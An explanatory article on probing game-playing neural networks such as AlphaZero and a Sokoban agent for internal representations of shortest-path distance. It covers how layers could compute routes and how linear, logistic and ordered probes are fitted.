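# Probing game-playing neural networks for internal representations of distance

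## What is a distance in a game, and what would it mean for a network to represent one?

A game-playing neural network takes in a position and outputs a move, using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. In many games the right move depends on how far one thing is from another, such as a pawn from the far edge, a box from its target, or an attack from checkmate. Programmers who write game engines by hand often compute such distances explicitly. A network is usually not given them, either as inputs or as training labels, so if it represents anything like a distance, it learned to do so because that helped it play.

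Researchers look for internal quantities of this kind with probes, small models trained to predict the quantity from the numbers inside the network. Few have looked for the length of a shortest path itself. Most have looked for related quantities, such as threats in chess or planned pushes in Sokoban, so it helps to define distance precisely.

### The network and its activations

A good example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the chess version's input as a stack of 8×8 grids. Twelve of them use ones and zeros to mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and others record castling rights, repetitions, the side to move and move counters. The full stack, which includes the positions of the last eight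 half-moves, has 119 grids.

This input passes through 20 layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives into a new array, here 8×8×256, or 16,384 numbers. These numbers are the layer's activations for that position. Moving a knight changes the activations but not the weights. Two small output stages follow the last layer. One assigns a probability to every move, and the other gives the value, a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end.

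The weights start out random. The program plays itself, choosing each move using a tree search that runs 800 simulated continuations, and these games become the training data. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps, bringing the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search and its value closer to the game's actual result. McGrath and colleagues ran a million such steps and saved the weights every thousand steps. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and researchers can use the checkpoints to feed the same position to the network at many stages of its training.

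*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent learned from reward alone, over 250 million moves, without search or an explicit model of the game in which to simulate moves. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square of an 8×8 board. The layers are recurrent, meaning that they carry an internal state from one move to the next, and they update that state three times before each move.

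To probe a game-playing network, a researcher runs many positions through it with its weights fixed, records one layer's activations for each, and labels each position with the separately computed quantity of interest. A linear probe predicts a number as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A logistic probe converts such a sum into the probability that a statement is true, such as "the goal is at most five steps away". Researchers judge a probe by how well it predicts the labels of positions it was not fitted to. A global probe uses a whole layer's activations, all 16,384 of them in McGrath and colleagues' probes. A local probe uses only the activations at or around one square, which can be as few as 32 in the Sokoban agent.

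### Kinds of distance

The straight-line distance between two squares $\Delta x$ columns and $\Delta y$ rows apart is $\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}$. Manhattan distance, $|\Delta x| + |\Delta y|$, counts the horizontal and vertical steps between them, ignoring obstacles. For squares three columns and four rows apart, the straight-line distance is 5 and the Manhattan distance is 7. Both depend only on the two squares' coordinates. Shortest-path distance is the smallest number of legal steps between two squares, taking walls and other obstacles into account, so it can also depend on squares far from both.

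Take a 5×5 grid. An agent that moves one square up, down, left or right stands at column 1, row 1, and its goal is at column 3, row 1. Column 2 is solid wall except for one gap, which in this drawing is in row 3 (A is the agent, G the goal, # a wall):

```
row 5   .  #  .  .  .
row 4   .  #  .  .  .
row 3   .  .  .  .  .
row 2   .  #  .  .  .
row 1   A  #  G  .  .
```

Suppose an agent and its goal are both in row 1, two columns apart, and the wall between them has one gap. If the gap is in row 3, the agent climbs two squares, crosses two columns and comes down two squares, for a total of 6 steps. The path takes 10 steps if the gap is in row 5 and 2 steps if it is in row 1. The Manhattan and straight-line distances are 2 in every case. Moving the gap from row 1 to row 5 changes only two squares of the board but adds eight steps to the path. If the gap is closed, there is no path, and the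 distance is infinite or undefined, depending on the convention.

Legal steps differ from game to game. A chess king can move diagonally, so it crosses an empty board between opposite corners in 7 moves, although the Manhattan distance is 14.

In a game with an opponent, distance can also mean the number of moves to a win, which is the smallest number within which one side can force victory whatever the other side plays. "Mate in three" is a distance in this sense. It is measured through the space of positions rather than across the board, and moving one pawn by one square can turn a mate in three into a draw.

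### Where distance matters in four games

Shortest paths are most explicit in Quoridor. Each player has a pawn and ten walls on a 9×9 board, and on each turn either moves the pawn or places a wall. The first pawn to reach the opposite edge wins. Walls can lengthen a pawn's route to that edge. Under the rules in *Quoridor is PSPACE-Complete* (Drop, Rin and van der Velde, 2026), a wall stays on the board once placed, and no player may place one that leaves either pawn without a path to its goal.

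In the undergraduate thesis *Mastering Quoridor* (2005), Glendenning tried several distance measures as inputs to a playing program. The Manhattan distance was fast to compute but a poor guide to the real route. To find the shortest path, Glendenning turned the board into a graph, with a point for each square and a link between neighbouring squares. Glendenning then deleted every link that a wall crosses, replaced the opposing pawn's square with the jumps that the rules allow over it, and ran a standard shortest-path algorithm. A pawn that jumps over its opponent covers two squares in one move, so the shortest path can be shorter than the Manhattan distance.

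A player with a short path can still lose. In *Solving Quoridor*, a blog post about solving the game on small boards, Slatton says any evaluation of a position will almost certainly use path length, but must also account for whether the opponent can cut the path. Drop and colleagues construct a position in which this decides the game. Black's pawn has 16*m* steps to go and White's has 24*m*, where *m* is the size of a maze elsewhere on the board. If Black still has several open corridors, White waits until Black's pawn is one turn from the edge, then walls off that corridor, which adds at least 32*m* steps to Black's path. If Black had used earlier turns to block all but one of his own corridors, White could not legally have blocked the last one, and Black would have won the race.

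In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Distance can be counted in at least two ways, by the agent's steps or by its pushes. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) describes a solver that counts pushes, on the grounds that walking moves the player without changing the puzzle. *LeanPlan* (2026), a work on automated planning, defines the push distance of a single box through a "push graph", in which two squares are linked if the agent can stand behind a box on one and push it to the other. Since each push moves one box, the sum of these distances over all boxes is a lower bound on the number of pushes in any solution. The true number may be larger because the sum ignores boxes that get in each other's way. Push distance also depends on direction. A single push can put a box against a wall, but the agent cannot then push it straight back.

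Distance can also mean how far the whole puzzle is from being solved. *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (2021) uses the number of steps the agent still needs to reach a solved position, as found by a search algorithm. It runs into the same problem as the closed gap in the 5×5 grid, because a box stuck in a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and it is then unclear what number to assign. Anyone fitting a probe to this distance has to drop such positions or invent a value for them.

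Hex has no moving pieces. Two players take turns filling cells on a rhombic board of hexagons, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite edges with a chain of stones. Selinger (2024) observes in *Longest winning paths in Hex* that a player needs at least 5 stones to connect on an empty 5×5 board, one for each row. On a partly filled board, the natural distance is the number of stones a player still needs to connect. This is the length of the shortest path between the player's edges that avoids cells the opponent has filled, counting each empty cell as one and each of the player's own stones as zero.

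That count assumes the opponent never responds. The documentation of Benzene, a Hex program, describes an evaluation that allows for a response by using the second-shortest connection between two cells, and by setting the distance to infinity where fewer than two connections exist. The rationale is that an opponent can usually block the best route with one stone. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) accounts for every defence by considering the smallest *k* such that the first player can guarantee a winning path of at most *k* stones. On an *n*×*n* board, *k* is at least *n*.

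Chess has the cleanest labels for a distance that fully accounts for the opponent. Endgame tablebases, databases built by working backwards from checkmated positions, store the exact result and the number of moves to reach it for every position with few enough pieces. No such table exists for positions with more pieces, so a probe for moves to mate has to use positions where a search finds the mate.

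### Decodable, learned, used

Suppose a probe predicts the shortest-path distance to the goal almost perfectly from the activations of some layer. Saying that the network "represents" this distance could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

The weakest claim is that the distance can be decoded from the activations. A fully visible board already determines the distance, so the network cannot have added information about it. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a layer can lose information about its input but never create any. It can, however, rearrange the information so that a simple readout can recover it. Sometimes a simple readout already works on the raw input, with no network involved. In the 5×5 example, if the input marks open squares with 1 and walls with 0, the exact shortest-path distance is a weighted sum of the five squares in column 2,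 with weights 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 from bottom to top. No fixed set of weights will do this when walls can be anywhere, so varied mazes are a much better test.

A stronger claim is that the network learned to represent the distance during training. A successful probe of the trained network is not enough to show this, because even a network with random weights expands the board into many more numbers, and a probe may be able to use some of them to predict the distance. Testing the claim therefore requires fitting the same kind of probe to the raw input, an untrained copy of the network, and early checkpoints. Bush and colleagues, for instance, fitted their probes to the raw Sokoban board as well as to the agent's activations.

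The strongest claim is that the network uses the distance to choose its moves. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of AlphaZero-style networks for Hex, warn that a network may encode information without using it, so they also test actual play. A probe may also succeed by reading a different quantity that varies with distance. Suppose the agent on the 5×5 grid receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, reduced by 10 percent for every step taken. With best play the reward is worth 0.81 at distance 2, about 0.53 at distance 6 and about 0.35 at distance 10. A network that estimates this value well contains a number that falls steadily as the distance grows, and a probe for distance could succeed by reading that number. On open boards a probe could also succeed by reading Manhattan distance, which equals the shortest path there. The usual remedy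 is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations to see whether the network's moves change as predicted. If raising or lowering the supposed distance doesn't change the moves, the evidence that the network uses it is weak.

### Seeing the board and keeping track of it

State tracking means keeping an internal record of the game's current state and updating it with every move. How much of it a network needs depends on its input. AlphaZero receives the whole position each turn, including castling rights, which the arrangement of pieces alone does not show. A distance decoded from its activations would therefore suggest computation on the current position but would not be evidence of memory. The Sokoban agent also receives the whole board at every step, so it does not need to store the boxes' locations, but its recurrent state could carry a plan from one move to the next.

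Some networks don't receive the full board as input, only the list of moves so far or the squares around the agent. In Quoridor, the shortest path at move 20 may depend on a wall placed at move 3, and a network that receives only moves has to infer the position of every relevant wall from that list. An agent on the 5×5 grid that sees one square in each direction can't distinguish a 6-step journey from a 10-step one until it finds the gap, and then it has to remember where the gap was. For these networks, a decodable distance would be evidence of state tracking, at least for the part of the board that affects the route. The evidence would be weak if distances simply tend to shrink as games go on, because a probe could then do well by decoding the number of moves played. Comparing games of equal length with walls in different places would distinguish state tracking from move counting.

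## How could the layers of a network compute a shortest path?

Manhattan distance takes little computation for a network. Suppose one input grid has a 1 at the agent's square, another has a 1 at the goal's square, and all other entries are 0. A sum over the first grid, weighted by column number, gives the agent's column, and the same sum over the second grid gives the goal's. If *t* is the difference between the two columns, its absolute value is |*t*| = max(0, *t*) + max(0, −*t*). Each term is the output of one rectified unit, the standard building block of these networks. Two more units do the same for the rows, and the four outputs add up to the distance.

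Shortest-path distance is the minimum length over all routes the walls allow, and no weighted sum of wall positions can compute it. In the 5×5 grid, opening a second gap in the wall, in row 1, reduces the distance to 2, a drop of 4 if the first gap is in row 3 and 8 if it is in row 5. A weighted sum gives each square a fixed weight, so opening the square in row 1 would change the total by the same amount in both cases.

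Comparing routes one at a time is not practical either. On an empty 8×8 board, 3,432 different shortest routes join opposite corners.

### The recursion

The usual solution is to compute the distance from every square at once. Write $d(v)$ for the number of steps from square $v$ to the goal. Then

$$d(\text{goal}) = 0, \qquad d(v) = 1 + \min_{u} d(u),$$

where $u$ runs over the open neighbours of $v$. This holds because the first step of any route leads to a neighbour, and the best route carries on with the best route from there.

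To solve it, put 0 on the goal and a large number, such as 100, on every other open square. Then recompute all the open squares except the goal together, round after round, using their neighbours' numbers from the round before. With the gap in row 3, round 1 puts a 1 on the squares above and to the right of the goal. Round 2 puts a 2 on three squares, including the one beside the gap. Round 3 reaches the gap, round 4 reaches the left-hand column, and round 6 reaches the agent in the bottom left corner:

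```
row 5   6  #  4  5  6
row 4   5  #  3  4  5
row 3   4  3  2  3  4
row 2   5  #  1  2  3
row 1   6  #  0  1  2
```

After *k* rounds, every square within *k* steps of the goal holds its true distance, so computing a route of *k* steps takes *k* rounds. If the gap is closed, the numbers in the left-hand column keep rising by 1 every round.

Several designs build this computation into a network. *Cooperative Motion Planning for Non-Holonomic Agents with Value Iteration Networks* (2017) starts from a grid with one zero and high values elsewhere, spreads the costs with one filter per action, and keeps the lowest cost on each square. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) does the same with rewards, so it takes the maximum over actions instead of the minimum. If the reward is 1 and shrinks by 10 percent per step, as in the earlier example, the recursion becomes $V(v) = 0.9 \max_u V(u)$, and each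 square ends up with the value $0.9^{d}$.

### From the recursion to layers

Weighted sums and rectified units can take a minimum exactly, because

$$\min(a,b) = a - \max(0,\, a-b).$$

For *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 this gives 7 − 4 = 3, and for *a* = 3 and *b* = 7 it gives 3 − 0 = 3. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) extends this to any number of inputs by repeated pairing. Comparing four neighbours therefore takes two layers. The first compares left with right and up with down, and the second compares the two results.

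A single layer of rectified units is not enough to find the minimum of three or more numbers if the inputs can be any real numbers. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) cites a proof by Rueß and colleagues that the maximum of three to twelve numbers needs exactly two layers. The same is true of the minimum, because reversing the signs turns one problem into the other.

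A method that compares no numbers takes less computation. Each square holds a flag, which starts at 1 on the goal and 0 everywhere else. In every round, an open square's flag becomes 1 if its own flag or a neighbour's was 1 in the round before, so the 1s spread outwards like a flood. A network can do this by adding up the flags of the square and its four neighbours, subtracting 5 if the square is a wall, and applying a threshold. For a whole number *s*, max(0, *s*) − max(0, *s* − 1) is 1 when *s* is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so two rectified units per square are enough. The flood advances one square per layer.

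Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a flooding network by hand in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*. The network repeatedly applies one convolutional layer, which uses the same weights at every square to compute that square's new activations from the square and its neighbours. Alongside the flags, the network keeps an "age" for each square, which rises by 1 in every round after the flood arrives. If the flood starts at the goal and runs for *T* rounds, a square at distance *d* ends with age *T* − *d*. On the 5×5 grid, the agent's square has age 4 after ten rounds. A local linear probe on that square could read the distance exactly. The flag on the agent's square after five rounds would also show whether the goal is at most five steps away.

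A network can learn to find paths without learning this method. Earle and colleagues also trained networks of the same type on 16×16 mazes. One network, with 48 channels, averaged about 97 percent accuracy on new mazes of that size and 89 percent on 32×32 mazes. In one example, a trained network first activates every open square, then strengthens the activations between the two ends of the route and gradually removes the rest, which does not require counting steps.

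### How far information can travel

A convolution with 3×3 filters computes each output from a square and its eight neighbours, so it passes information one square in any direction, including diagonally. After *L* such convolutions, an activation can depend only on squares up to *L* away.

McGrath and colleagues count 20 layers in AlphaZero's chess network. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), another study of AlphaZero, 19 of these are "residual blocks" with two convolutions each. The first layer has one, which brings the total to 39 convolutions. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the same total for the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program with a similar network, and 79 for the larger one.

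Opposite corners of a chessboard are 7 squares apart, so information needs 7 convolutions to cross the board and arrives by the end of layer 4. Before then, a local probe at one corner cannot recover anything that depends on the opposite corner. A global probe can, because it takes both corners as input and combines them itself.

Following a winding route takes more steps than crossing the board. In an 8×8 maze whose only corridor runs back and forth along rows 1, 3, 5 and 7, the route from end to end is 34 steps long. A flood that moves one step per convolution would reach the end within AlphaZero's 39 convolutions. A network that took the minimum over four neighbours, at two convolutions per step, would cover only 19 steps. Storing the count could also be difficult, because McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero cuts off activations at 15 for numerical stability. A counter that rose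 by 1 per step would stop at 15, so the network would have to count in smaller units.

These figures apply to simple step-by-step methods and are not strict limits. A network that held a distance for every pair of squares could double the length it covers each round by joining two routes at a midpoint, but it would have to store 4,096 numbers for an 8×8 board. Earle and colleagues suggest that networks could use extra channels to replace sequential steps with parallel ones. Their hand-coded network does this by flooding from both ends of the route, which halves the number of rounds. On the 5×5 grid, the two floods meet in the gap after three rounds instead of six. The network then traces the route outwards from the meeting point, each time moving to a neighbour whose age is greater by 1.

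A network with a fixed number of layers has more difficulty with larger mazes. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original value iteration network solved none of the 35×35 mazes whose routes were longer than 60 steps. Their modified version, with 5,000 layers, could handle routes of 1,800 steps in 100×100 mazes. Too few layers can't fully explain the original's failure, because Wang and colleagues tried up to 600 layers on the 35×35 mazes. The original also applies the same movement rule everywhere, whether or not a wall is in the way, and very deep networks are hard to train. The new version computes the rule from the local map. During training, it also receives feedback at intermediate layers, but only at those whose depth is at least the number of steps in the route.

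A recurrent network can repeat the same layers as many times as a problem requires. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained one on 9×9 mazes and used it to solve 59×59 and 201×201 mazes by running it for more repetitions. They fed the maze back in at every repetition so that the network still had access to the walls, as Earle and colleagues do in their hand-coded network.

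A network could find the route through a huge maze without computing distances, though. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined the network that Bansal and colleagues had trained. Its output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of 143,000 test mazes. This method turns any open square with only one open neighbour into a wall, except the start and the end, and repeats until no such square is left. The training mazes had no loops, so dead-end filling would leave exactly one route, and there were no route lengths to compare. On the 5×5 grid with its gap in row 3, it would close the two squares at the top left and then stop, leaving all 15 squares on the goal's side open.

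Knutson and colleagues found that the network fails on mazes with loops in the same way as dead-end filling, by leaving the loops in its answer. The match is imperfect, because dead-end filling works on a loop-free maze wherever the start is, but the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent once the start could have more than one open neighbour.

### Path channels in a Sokoban network

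The best-understood route-finder in a game-playing network is a Sokoban agent. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used its weights to work out much of its method. The agent has the same design as the one Bush and colleagues probed, with the equivalent of nine layers of sequential computation per move. It learned from 2 billion moves on 10×10 boards whose outer squares are always wall.

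Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and the values of one such number across the board make up a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves as directions on squares. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. Twenty of the path channels store box movements, ten store the agent's own movements, and 29 mix several directions. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. Having both lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions at different times. Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent.

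The network builds a plan from both ends. The filters that read the board first activate a few squares beside each box and each target. Small filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments. If "box right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, which extends a plan forward from a box. Another activates it on the square to the left, which extends a plan backward from a target. Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker, so a plan tends to run straight until something blocks it. Bush and colleagues had already suggested, based on their probes, that the agent searches from both ends and extends several plans in parallel, and the kernels show how the weights do this.

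Obstacles put negative activation into the path channels, which stops a plan from running through a wall. The extension kernels also carry this negative activation back along the plan and erase its last few squares. In one 20×20 level, the plan growing back from the target went straight at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative activation weakened the plan as far back as the junction, and a new plan then grew along the other branch and connected with the box.

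When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes diverge, and the strongest activation wins. If the routes are equally good, a slight bias in the weights breaks the tie. Plans grow one square per convolution, so the two ends of a shorter route tend to meet first, and that route usually wins without the network ever comparing lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly completed routes, one 13 steps long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the 13-step route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two, it chose the shorter route. Both outcomes are what a race between growing plans would produce, though the test used only one constructed level.

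The race also has a limited range. On the 20×20 level, plans grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves, and the agent solved the level. On a 40×40 version, the activations faded as the plan grew, the plan could not get beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. It solved zig-zag levels up to 15×15 but none that were larger. The cause cannot simply be a shortage of layers, because the network goes on computing with every move. Taufeeque and colleagues think that training on small boards made the kernels only strong enough for short plans. Multiplying the kernels that update the recurrent state by 1.2 allowed the agent to solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the other level up to 40×40. (The paper is inconsistent on this factor. In the main text it is 1.4 for a 40×40 level, but the appendix has a run at 1.4 getting stuck in a loop on such a level.)

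The agent's output stage only accepts 10×10 boards, so for larger ones Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that predicts the agent's next move with 77.9 percent accuracy. The probe's errors could explain some of the failures, but not the fading, which is visible in the path channels themselves.

The same channels, extension kernels and competition appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. The account is still incomplete, because a small change to an obstacle's shape can sometimes switch the agent to a different plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain why.

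### A route without a length

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the path channels do not "capture plan length at all", although one might expect longer routes to have weaker activations because the agent loses 0.1 of reward for every step. They think the network's value output probably accounts for length by counting the active squares.

The 5×5 grid shows what this would mean for a probe. If a network stored the agent's route as directions, the left part of the board would look like this with the gap in row 3:

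```
row 3   →  →  ↓
row 2   ↑  #  ↓
row 1   ↑  #  G
```

The route has six arrows, but it would have ten if the gap were in row 5. The agent's own square, at the bottom left, holds the same upward arrow in both cases, so a local probe there could not distinguish the two distances. A global linear probe could distinguish them by giving every arrow a weight of 1 and adding up the weights. But the probe would be doing that addition, which the network itself might never do.

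In the real Sokoban network, the count would also be noisy. Activations vary in strength, several channels record the same push, and rejected routes and plans for other boxes add their own activations. Bush and colleagues probed each square for the direction of the next push, which is closer to what this network stores. If a network ran the recursion or kept an age count, a local probe on the agent's square could read the distance directly. Fitting both local and global probes can therefore help distinguish a stored distance from a stored route.

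## How is a distance read from activations with linear and logistic probes?

Local and global probes both start from a table that pairs each position's activations with its true distance. Building the table takes at least as much care as fitting the probe, because a poor choice of positions can make its error misleadingly low.

### Building the data

The positions should come from many mazes, with the walls, agent and goal in different places. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows the risk of using one maze. A nonlinear probe for the number of steps to the goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether its input was the goal's raw coordinates, a random projection of them or a learned representation. In a fixed maze, the goal's location determines every distance to it, so the score is not evidence about the representation.

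The mazes should also vary in wall density, because shortest-path and Manhattan distance are equal on an open board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on grids from 7×7 to 15×15 with six wall densities, from empty grids to mazes without loops. Such a set includes many pairs of squares that are close in Manhattan distance but far apart by the shortest path.

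The choice of which steps in an episode to use also matters. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, left out the first five steps of every episode because the agent's plan was still forming. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), where the agent has to explore to learn the layout, the reported scores are averages over steps 500 to 1,000.

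Breadth-first search computes the true distances by numbering the squares outwards from the goal. It works like the recursion in the previous section, but stops when it can reach no new squares, so squares cut off from the goal get no distance. A single search covers every square where the agent could stand. The same program can compute push distances in Sokoban if it runs on the push graph instead of the board.

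The researcher then records the activations of every layer. For a recurrent network, the researcher must also choose when to record them. Bush and colleagues read the Sokoban agent's state after the last of its three updates before each move. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, fitted a separate probe at every recurrent step of a network that solves 30×30 mazes. Each layer at each checkpoint also gets its own probe, so probing for a single quantity across AlphaZero's 20 layers and 1,000 checkpoints would take 20,000 probes.

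Finally, the researcher divides the examples into three sets: a training set to fit the probe, a validation set to choose its settings, and a test set to measure its error. All positions from one maze or game should go into the same set, because a step along a corridor changes the distance by 1 and leaves every wall in place, so a test position one step from a training position is nearly the same as it. Bush and colleagues fitted their probes to 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate collection of levels.

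*Emergent World Representations* (2022), which examines a network trained on Othello moves, instead splits individual positions at random, with 80 percent for fitting and 20 percent for validation. McGrath and colleagues also sampled by position, but they removed duplicates first and, for continuous quantities, drew only 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, so close neighbours were probably rare.

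### The linear probe

A linear probe predicts the distance as

$$\hat d = w\cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_Dh_D + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of $D$ activations, $w$ holds one weight for each, and $b$ is a constant. For the age counter in the hand-coded flooding network, which stands at $10-d$ after ten rounds, the weight would be −1 and $b$ would be 10.

Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the mean squared error over the $N$ positions in the fitting set:

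$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot h_n + b - d_n\right)^2.$$

With squared error, one error of 4 steps adds as much to the loss as sixteen errors of 1 step. When the activations leave the distance uncertain, predicting the average of the possible distances minimises the expected loss.

The number of weights is a problem. Each of AlphaZero's layers has 16,384 activations, and with fewer positions than that, a linear probe can usually match any labels exactly, even random numbers. Its error on new positions would then be poor. To prevent this, researchers add a penalty for large weights to the loss. The two common ones are

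$$\text{L1: } \lambda\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{L2: } \lambda\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength.

The L1 penalty makes many weights exactly zero. Reducing a weight by a small amount lowers the L1 penalty equally whether the weight is large or tiny, so an activation that barely improves the fit gets a weight of zero. The same reduction lowers the L2 penalty by less as the weight gets smaller, so L2 makes weights small but rarely zero.

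Suppose two activations both equal half the distance. Weights of 2 and 0 predict the distance perfectly, and so do weights of 1 and 1. The L1 penalty is 2λ for either pair, while the L2 penalty is 4λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so L2 spreads the weight evenly. Spreading helps if each activation has its own noise, because the noise partly cancels. L2 therefore suits a distance that many activations carry weakly. L1 suits a distance that a few activations carry strongly, and it also shows which activations those are.

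McGrath and colleagues chose L1 and note that it can miss information. For example, if a channel is active on the square of any enemy queen that can be captured, an L1 probe may keep weights only on the squares where this happens most often. Its predictions are then imperfect even though the channel holds all the information. Similarly, if a route is stored as arrows, an L1 probe could drop squares that routes seldom cross and undercount the routes that do cross them. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses L2 probes, also called ridge probes, to read the straight-line distance between a robot's gripper and an object from the network that controls the robot.

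Both penalties depend on the scale of the activations. A channel that ranges from 0 to 0.1 needs a weight a hundred times larger than a channel that ranges from 0 to 10 to have the same effect, so its penalty is larger. Researchers usually correct for this by rescaling every activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before fitting. They then fit the probe with several values of λ and keep the value that gives the lowest error on the validation set. For linear probes, McGrath and colleagues chose λ from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01.

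### Logistic probes

To predict whether the goal is at most *k* steps away, a logistic probe puts the weighted sum through a function σ:

$$P(d\le k) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This function turns 0 into a probability of 0.5, large positive numbers into probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers into probabilities near 0. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, and it has no upper limit. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes for continuous quantities and logistic probes for yes-or-no ones, and fitted both by squared error. For a logistic probe, squared error is at most 1 for any one position, so confident mistakes influence the fit less than they would with cross-entropy. The L1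 and L2 penalties work as before.

Separate logistic probes for different values of *k* can contradict each other. One might give a 60 percent chance that the goal is within 3 steps while another gives a 50 percent chance that it is within 4. An ordered logistic probe avoids this by using the same weights for every *k*:

$$P(d\le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - w\cdot h), \qquad \theta_0 < \theta_1 < \theta_2 < \dots$$

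Here $w\cdot h$ is a single score that rises with distance, and fitting finds the thresholds $\theta_k$ together with the weights. Suppose distances run from 1 to 4, the thresholds for 1, 2 and 3 steps are 0, 2 and 4, and a position has a score of 2. The probe then gives these probabilities:

| *k* | P(d ≤ k) | P(d > k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
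| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The expected distance is the sum of the last column:

$$E[d] = \sum_{k\ge 0} P(d>k) = 1 + 0.88 + 0.50 + 0.12 = 2.5.$$

This works because a distance of 3, for example, is greater than 0, 1 and 2 but not 3, so it contributes to three terms. The result is measured in steps, so it is directly comparable with a linear probe's prediction.

A multi-class probe divides the distances into bins, such as 0–2, 3–5, 6–10 and more than 10, and gives every bin its own weights:

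$$P(\text{bin } j) = \frac{e^{w_j\cdot h + b_j}}{\sum_i e^{w_i\cdot h + b_i}}.$$

This formula is called a softmax. It doesn't assume that one score rises steadily with distance, so it can handle a network that has one set of activations for short routes and another for long ones. However, it needs more weights, and the loss penalizes mistaking 0–2 for 3–5 as heavily as mistaking it for more than 10. Du, Hong and colleagues (*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, 2025) fitted softmax probes with cross-entropy at all eight layers of a network trained on Othello moves, but to predict the contents of squares, not distances.

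### Choosing a readout

A linear probe is the natural choice when every position has a distance and the activations rise or fall in proportion to it.

**Unreachable goals.** Assigning an arbitrary distance such as 100 to mazes without a route would let a few of them dominate a linear probe's fit. It is better to fit a logistic probe for whether a route exists, and a linear probe only to the positions where one does. The ordered probe can predict both whether a route exists and how long it is. If *K* is the longest finite distance in the data, its probability for distances greater than *K* is the probability that there is no route. The expected distance then has to be conditional on a route existing, because otherwise it would be infinite. One of the yes-or-no targets in Rodrigues and Kang's maze probes is whether the start and goal are connected.

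**Skewed distances.** When a linear probe is fitted by least squares, an error of 20 steps on one long route adds as much to the squared error as errors of 2 steps on a hundred other positions. A logistic probe for "at most five steps" avoids this because its label is the same whether a distant goal is 20 or 60 steps away. Another option is to fit a linear probe to log *d*, or to log(1 + *d*) if some distances are 0. On the log *d* scale, mistaking 2 steps for 4 is as large an error as mistaking 20 for 40. However, the predictions tend to be low when converted back to steps. If 2 and 8 steps are equally likely, the average is 5, but the average of the logarithms converts back to 4.

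A logarithmic target also suits a network whose activations grow more slowly as the distance increases, but activations may follow a different curve. Suppose an activation equals $0.9^d$, as in the earlier example, so it determines the distance exactly. A linear probe on it would have an R² of 0.98 if distances from 1 to 10 were equally common, but only 0.72 if the range were 1 to 50. An ordered probe with a weak penalty could separate all the distances in both cases, because its thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. A linear probe with $0.9^d$ as its target could also separate them.

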